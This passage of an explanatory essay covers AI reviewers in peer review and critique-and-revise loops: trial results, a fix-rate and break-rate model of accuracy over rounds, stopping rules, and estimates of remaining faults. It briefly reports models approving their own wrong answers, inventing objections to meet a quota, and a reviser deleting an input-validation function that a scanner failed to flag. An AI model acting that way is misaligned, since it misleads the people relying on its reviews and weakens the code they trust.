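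Combining critics finds more errors, but it also combines their false alarms and nitpicks, which Litvak did not measure. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts checked 316 mistakes that a GPT-5 system reported in published AI papers and found that 83.2% were real. That precision is high for a critic, but the system looked only for objective mistakes. It did not assess novelty, significance or clarity, the judgements that caused the most complaints at AAAI.

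### Later trials in 2026

ICML ran a randomised experiment, reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026), that compared human reviewers who were banned from using language models with others who could use them for limited help. The policy had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence, although reviews were 5.5–7% longer where AI was allowed. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway. The two groups therefore differed less in AI use than planned, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of a ban than about the effect of AI help.

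King and Worthington (2026) report the most favourable result for AI reviewers in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid experts, covering 124 academic papers. GPT-5.5 and former journal editors judged the reviews with the reviewers' identities hidden. The AI reviews were rated better on every criterion, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the experts'.

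This suggests that false alarms are now a smaller problem for the best AI reviewers than for people, at least under these conditions. It is weaker evidence about whether AI can identify the weakness that should justify rejecting a paper, because the service that commissioned the human reviews asked for comprehensive, constructive advice and told reviewers not to focus on whether a paper was good enough for a particular journal. King and Worthington cite comparisons at two journals, with conflicting results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT about 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, while editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

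Two more studies have been announced but have not yet reported results. NeurIPS designed a randomised comparison of reviewers working alone, reviewers with open-ended AI help and reviewers with guided AI help. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a study of the usefulness and factual accuracy of AI reviews at a conference on language processing.

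AI feedback can also reach authors before they submit. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, describes a Google tool that gave private feedback on about 4,500 papers before the ICML deadline. Among survey respondents whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among those whose papers had experimental results, 31% said it had prompted them to run new experiments.

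These changes are much larger than the 14 extra words at ICLR, but they come from 869 volunteers, and the survey didn't measure whether the papers improved. An author may spend a day on an experiment that only answers a nitpick. Organisers could test whether the tool improves papers by offering it to a random half of the authors who ask for it, then having experts compare the two groups' papers without knowing who had used it.

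## When to stop asking for more critique

A model asked for another critique will usually produce more objections, even after the author has dealt with all the earlier ones. Whether another round is worthwhile depends on how many faults remain and how repeated revision affects the work.

### Accuracy over many rounds

The condition for a single round weighs the answers it fixes against the answers it breaks. A loop applies the fix rate f and the break rate b again and again:

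accuracy next = (1 − b) × accuracy now + f × (1 − accuracy now).

The first term counts the right answers that stay right, and the second counts the wrong answers that the round fixes. Accuracy stops changing when a round breaks as many answers as it fixes, which happens when b × accuracy = f × (1 − accuracy). Solving this gives a ceiling of

f / (f + b).

To see how quickly accuracy gets there, call the ceiling C and subtract it from both sides of the first equation. Because f = (f + b)C, the result simplifies to

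accuracy next − C = (1 − b − f) × (accuracy now − C).

Each round therefore multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − b − f. The table shows two loops that start with 60% of answers right and shrink the gap by a quarter each round.

| Rounds | f = 20%, b = 5% | f = 10%, b = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 71.6% | 48.4% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 44.7% |
| Ceiling | 80% | 40% |

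In the second loop the "ceiling" is below the starting point, and accuracy falls towards it.

Starting below the ceiling is equivalent to meeting the one-round condition. If the two rates stay constant and add up to less than 100%, each later round changes accuracy in the same direction as the first, with any gains shrinking each time, so accuracy never rises and then falls.

### How well constant rates fit real loops

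This model comes from *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. Zhe Yang and colleagues measured the two rates over one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. They tested eight language models and eight sets of questions, though not every combination, and their plots show the predicted and measured curves close together. They don't report the average error.

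In their most striking test, they gave Llama 3 8B first answers that were right 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time, and accuracy ended up at about the same level in every case. When they instead asked the model "Are you sure?" about its answers to school maths problems, accuracy fell from round to round towards a stable lower level, as in the second column of the table.

These experiments suited the model because the researchers repeated the question without a written critique and used only the latest answer in each round. In many critique loops, the reviser sees every earlier draft and objection, so the rates are more likely to change.

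Two other studies report enough detail to try the same kind of prediction on loops with a critic. In *SEPAL* (2026), teams of models revised their answers over four rounds. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, revised its answers to school maths problems five times. In one version of that experiment, the reviser worked from a copy of the problem with a number or condition changed, while the critic saw the original. The predictions below apply the first round's rates to all later rounds.

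| Experiment | First answer | Predicted final accuracy | Measured final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEPAL, four rounds | 72.6% | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| Wu and colleagues, ordinary problems, five rounds | 74.0% | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Wu and colleagues, corrupted problems, five rounds | 70.0% | 28.9% | 11.6% |

Predictions that assumed constant rates were too optimistic each time, probably because, at least in the first two cases, the easy errors were fixed first. Suppose there are 20 easy errors and 20 hard ones, and each round fixes 40% of the remaining easy errors but none of the hard ones. The first round fixes 8 of the 40 errors, or 20%. The second round starts with 12 easy errors and 20 hard ones, so it fixes only 15%.

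*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found a difference between models that fits this explanation. GPT-3.5 kept correcting errors through the third round, when its correction rate reached 68%. The stronger DeepSeek levelled off at 20% after one round. Calculation slips, which a model can often catch by rechecking, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's.

Most of the benefit tends to come from the first round of critique. In *SEPAL*, that round produced 89.2% of the total gain. Over the next three rounds, the share of answers that had gone from wrong to right grew by 1.29 points, while the share that had gone from right to wrong grew by 0.89. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) also got most of its improvement from the first correction, and further rounds sometimes lowered accuracy slightly. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, models that revised their own answers up to five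 times gained almost nothing after the first pass.

### Damage from long loops

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, asked GPT-4o to improve ten short programs ten times, feeding each version into the next request. They repeated this with four kinds of request. The programs averaged 2.1 security flaws in the early versions and 6.2 in the last three rounds.

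| What the request asked for | Distinct flaws over all rounds |
|---|---|
| New features | 158 |
| Speed or lower memory use | 124 |
| "Improvement" in general | 67 |
| Better security | 38 |

In one case, GPT-4o was asked to make a program faster, and in the first round it removed a check on the size of a block of memory. By the tenth round, the program had complicated memory handling that risked writing past the end of a block.

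The study's best-known figure, a 37.6% rise in critical flaws after five rounds, is hard to interpret because a percentage rise needs a starting number above zero, and experts and scanning tools had found no flaws in the original programs. The clean start also means that security could only get worse. In the model's terms, every program began at 100%, where only the break rate matters. The results therefore show that repeated rewriting can damage good code, but not what it would do to code that already had flaws. The study also had no separate critic, and programs that gain features usually gain flaws too.

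*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 24 programs. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, a scanner found more flaws than at the start in 43.7% of runs, and in 28.6% of the runs that asked for better security. For three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was between 4.2% and 10.5%, but that counted only flaws of high or critical severity, so it doesn't show how much safer those models were. On GPT-5-Nano, a loop of criticism and rewriting gave the same 11.5% as plain rewriting.

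### Stopping when the critic finds nothing

Stopping when the critic has no more objections, the most natural rule, is too early if the critic misses faults. Chen and colleagues tried rejecting any revision in which a security scanner found a new flaw, and by the scanner's count no program got worse. But Claude Opus 4.5, reviewing the code separately, found more hidden security problems than at the start in 20.8% of runs, compared with 12.5% when nothing screened the revisions. That difference is only eight runs out of 96 and could be chance, but the scanner's count was clearly misleading. In one run, when asked to simplify the code, the model revising it deleted the function that validated users' input, and the scanner had no rule against that.

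The same rule may never stop a loop if the critic always objects to something. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes GPT-4o repeatedly improving its own instructions. The instructions settled at 200–300 words, but about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new, even though there was no evidence that the previous version was faulty.

Making the critic harder to satisfy doesn't necessarily help. Wu and colleagues asked their critic for eight verdicts on each answer. On the corrupted problems, stopping once a majority approved gave 69.0% accuracy, close to the 70.0% of the first answers. Requiring seven approvals out of eight gave 56.2%, because more right answers went back to a reviser that usually spoiled them. (Systems that demand several clean passes in a row take the same risk, although a good reviser makes it much smaller.)

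### A fixed number of rounds

A fixed limit on rounds guarantees that the loop ends, and Shukla and colleagues recommend no more than three before a person reviews the code. But as *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) points out, the limit is the same regardless of what the model has written. An easy task may be finished after one round, while a hard one may still be unfinished at the limit. In *SEPAL*, going from one round to four raised the gain on one set of questions from 5.68 to 6.91 points but lowered it on another from 4.02 to 3.33.

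*Semantic Early-Stopping* proposes ending the loop when successive drafts stop changing in meaning. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) gives this some support because it found that repeated refinement changes a text quickly at first and then very little. But a text that has stopped changing may still be wrong. Freeman and colleagues note that two very similar answers can leave out the same thing.

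### No severe objection remains

Ignoring minor objections stops nitpicks from prolonging the loop, but the rule depends on accurate severity labels. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had models review 110 short programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. The models could mark an objection as advisory or as serious enough to block the program. Over eight readings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised some objection to 59.1% of the faulty programs but blocked only about 4%.

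Anyone who waited for a blocking objection would have accepted nearly all the faulty code. But acting on every objection would have wasted effort, because the model also objected to 34.0% of a sample of correct programs. Some of its objections to faulty programs may not have been about the real fault.

### When the next round costs more than it is worth

Another round of critique, like a single objection, is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. In the first loop above, the first three rounds add 5, 3.75 and about 2.8 percentage points. If a right answer is worth $10 and a round costs $0.30 per answer, those rounds are worth $0.50, $0.375 and about $0.28 per answer, so the loop should stop after two. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) likewise compares the expected improvement with the cost of running the model again.

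The rule also works for individual answers. If an answer has a chance c of being right, another round changes that chance by (1 − c)f − cb on average. Leaving aside the resources a round uses, revision helps only while c is below f / (f + b), which is the same value as the ceiling. With a fix rate f of 20% and a break rate b of 5%, the loop should stop revising an answer once it is more than 80% likely to be right.

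Wu and colleagues tested this rule by estimating c from the critic's eight votes, and f and b from up to 300 revisions they had marked as right or wrong. They compared it with a more cautious rule, which keeps the earlier answer unless a revision gets at least five more votes. The last column uses Llama 3 8B, which, as the critic, approved 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones.

| Rule | Ordinary problems | Corrupted problems | Corrupted problems, Llama 3 8B |
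|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 74.0% | 70.0% | 80.3% |
| Always five rounds | 87.5% | 11.6% | 5.7% |
| Stop when the expected gain ends | 84.5% | 72.2% | 22.3% |
| Keep the earlier answer unless the votes clearly favour the new one | 81.0% | 74.2% | 79.3% |

Estimating the gain worked well when the critic could at least sometimes tell right answers from wrong ones. With Llama 3 8B, the votes contained almost no information, the estimates were badly wrong, and the loop kept revising good answers. The cautious rule avoided this failure but gave up half the possible gain on ordinary problems.

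These are small, old models, and a reviser that reads the wrong problem is an extreme case, though it resembles one that has misunderstood the task. One example shows how such a loop can appear to be working. The first answer, $75, was right but got only four of the critic's eight votes. The reviser, whose copy of the problem said 17 minutes instead of 10, changed the answer to $40, which was wrong but got six votes.

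### Why a quota of flaws invites false alarms

Freeman and colleagues avoid the question of when to stop by having a model write a draft, name exactly three flaws in it and revise it once. They fixed the number of flaws to prevent a "vacuous non-critique", which is a reasonable concern because models have often approved their own wrong answers.

If a critic must give three objections, at least two will be false alarms or nitpicks when the draft has only one flaw, and at least two flaws will go unmentioned when it has five. Repeating the request produces more false alarms and nitpicks. Suppose a draft has four flaws, and the critic finds as many as it can while the reviser fixes each one without adding others. The first critique can contain three real flaws, the second only one and the third none. Even with this ideal critic and reviser, five of the nine objections are false alarms or nitpicks,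 and a real reviser could break something by acting on them.

Freeman and colleagues report that the revised draft was better in all ten trials, but every trial used the same task, and the model that wrote the drafts also judged them. They didn't compare requiring a set number of flaws with asking for up to three and allowing the answer "none", which would remove the need to invent flaws.

### Estimating how many faults remain

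None of these rules gives an estimate of how many faults are left. Two independent critics can provide one, using a method the mathematician George Pólya described for proofreaders in 1975.

Suppose one critic finds 12 faults and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second critic found half of the 12 faults the first one found. If it also found half of all the faults, there are about 20 in total. Together the two critics found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about 4 have not been found.

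Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, gives the general argument. If there are N faults and the critics find shares r and s of them, they find about rN and sN faults. If they work independently, they have about rsN in common. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives N:

total faults ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both.

Researchers in software inspection used such estimates to decide whether a document needed more review. A large overlap suggested that few faults were left. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) warns that a suitable estimate needs at least four inspectors, and the example shows why two may not be enough. With 5 shared faults instead of 6, the estimate of remaining faults rises from 4 to 7, and with 7 shared it falls to about 2.

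If the critics find no faults in common, the formula divides by zero. A common correction adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, but it can't make up for missing information. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to a case in which one reviewer found nothing and the other found 12 faults. The estimated total is 12, which implies that no faults remain, but the first reviewer's failure to find any is not evidence of that.

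False alarms, by contrast, inflate the estimate. If each critic in the example also raised three false alarms of its own, the counts would be 15 and 13 with 6 in common, and the estimate would rise from 20 to about 33. Someone therefore has to check the objections first and recognise when two differently worded objections describe the same fault.

### Two copies of one model

Two runs of the same critic tend to find the same faults and miss the same ones, so comparing them tends to underestimate how many faults remain. Suppose a program has 20 faults, and each run finds 12, of which 11 are the same. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 12 × 12 / 11, or about 13. The runs have found 13 between them, so the program appears to have no faults left when it has 7.

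Dong's experiment shows how strong this effect can be. A single reading by GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% of the faulty programs on average. Eight readings caught 30.0%, but would have caught about 60% if each reading had the same independent chance of catching each program. The eight readings also blocked 16.0% of the correct programs. Another model, run at a setting that removes most of the randomness from its output, changed its verdict between readings on only 3 of the 110 faulty programs, so comparing two of its readings would suggest that it had found nearly everything.

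Repeated runs don't always overlap so much. Dong cites SPOT, a 2025 test on published scientific papers, in which models rarely found the same errors twice. But no model's precision on SPOT was above 6.1%, and runs that produce mostly false alarms won't overlap much.

Combining 20 readings by three different models raised the share of faulty programs caught to 48.2%, but also raised the share of correct programs blocked to 36.0%. None of the three models caught the remaining 57 of the 110 faulty programs. Two models later examined those 57 and judged that for 44 of them the instructions didn't settle what the program should do, so a critic may have had no way to recognise the fault.

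Models from different companies aren't fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same developer or are both highly accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. Models that make the same errors in forecasting may well miss the same faults in a critique, though the tasks differ.

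Even two unrelated critics will find too many of the same faults if some are easier to find than others. Suppose 10 of 20 faults are obvious and both critics find them all, but each has a 10% chance of finding each of the other 10. Each critic finds about 11 faults, they share about 10, and the formula gives a total of about 12 instead of 20. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) explains that some later versions of the method allow for differences in difficulty, but these need more than two critics.

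After someone removes the false alarms, the estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. A high estimate is a good reason to ask for another critique, preferably from a different kind of critic, but a low one is only weak evidence that the work is sound.
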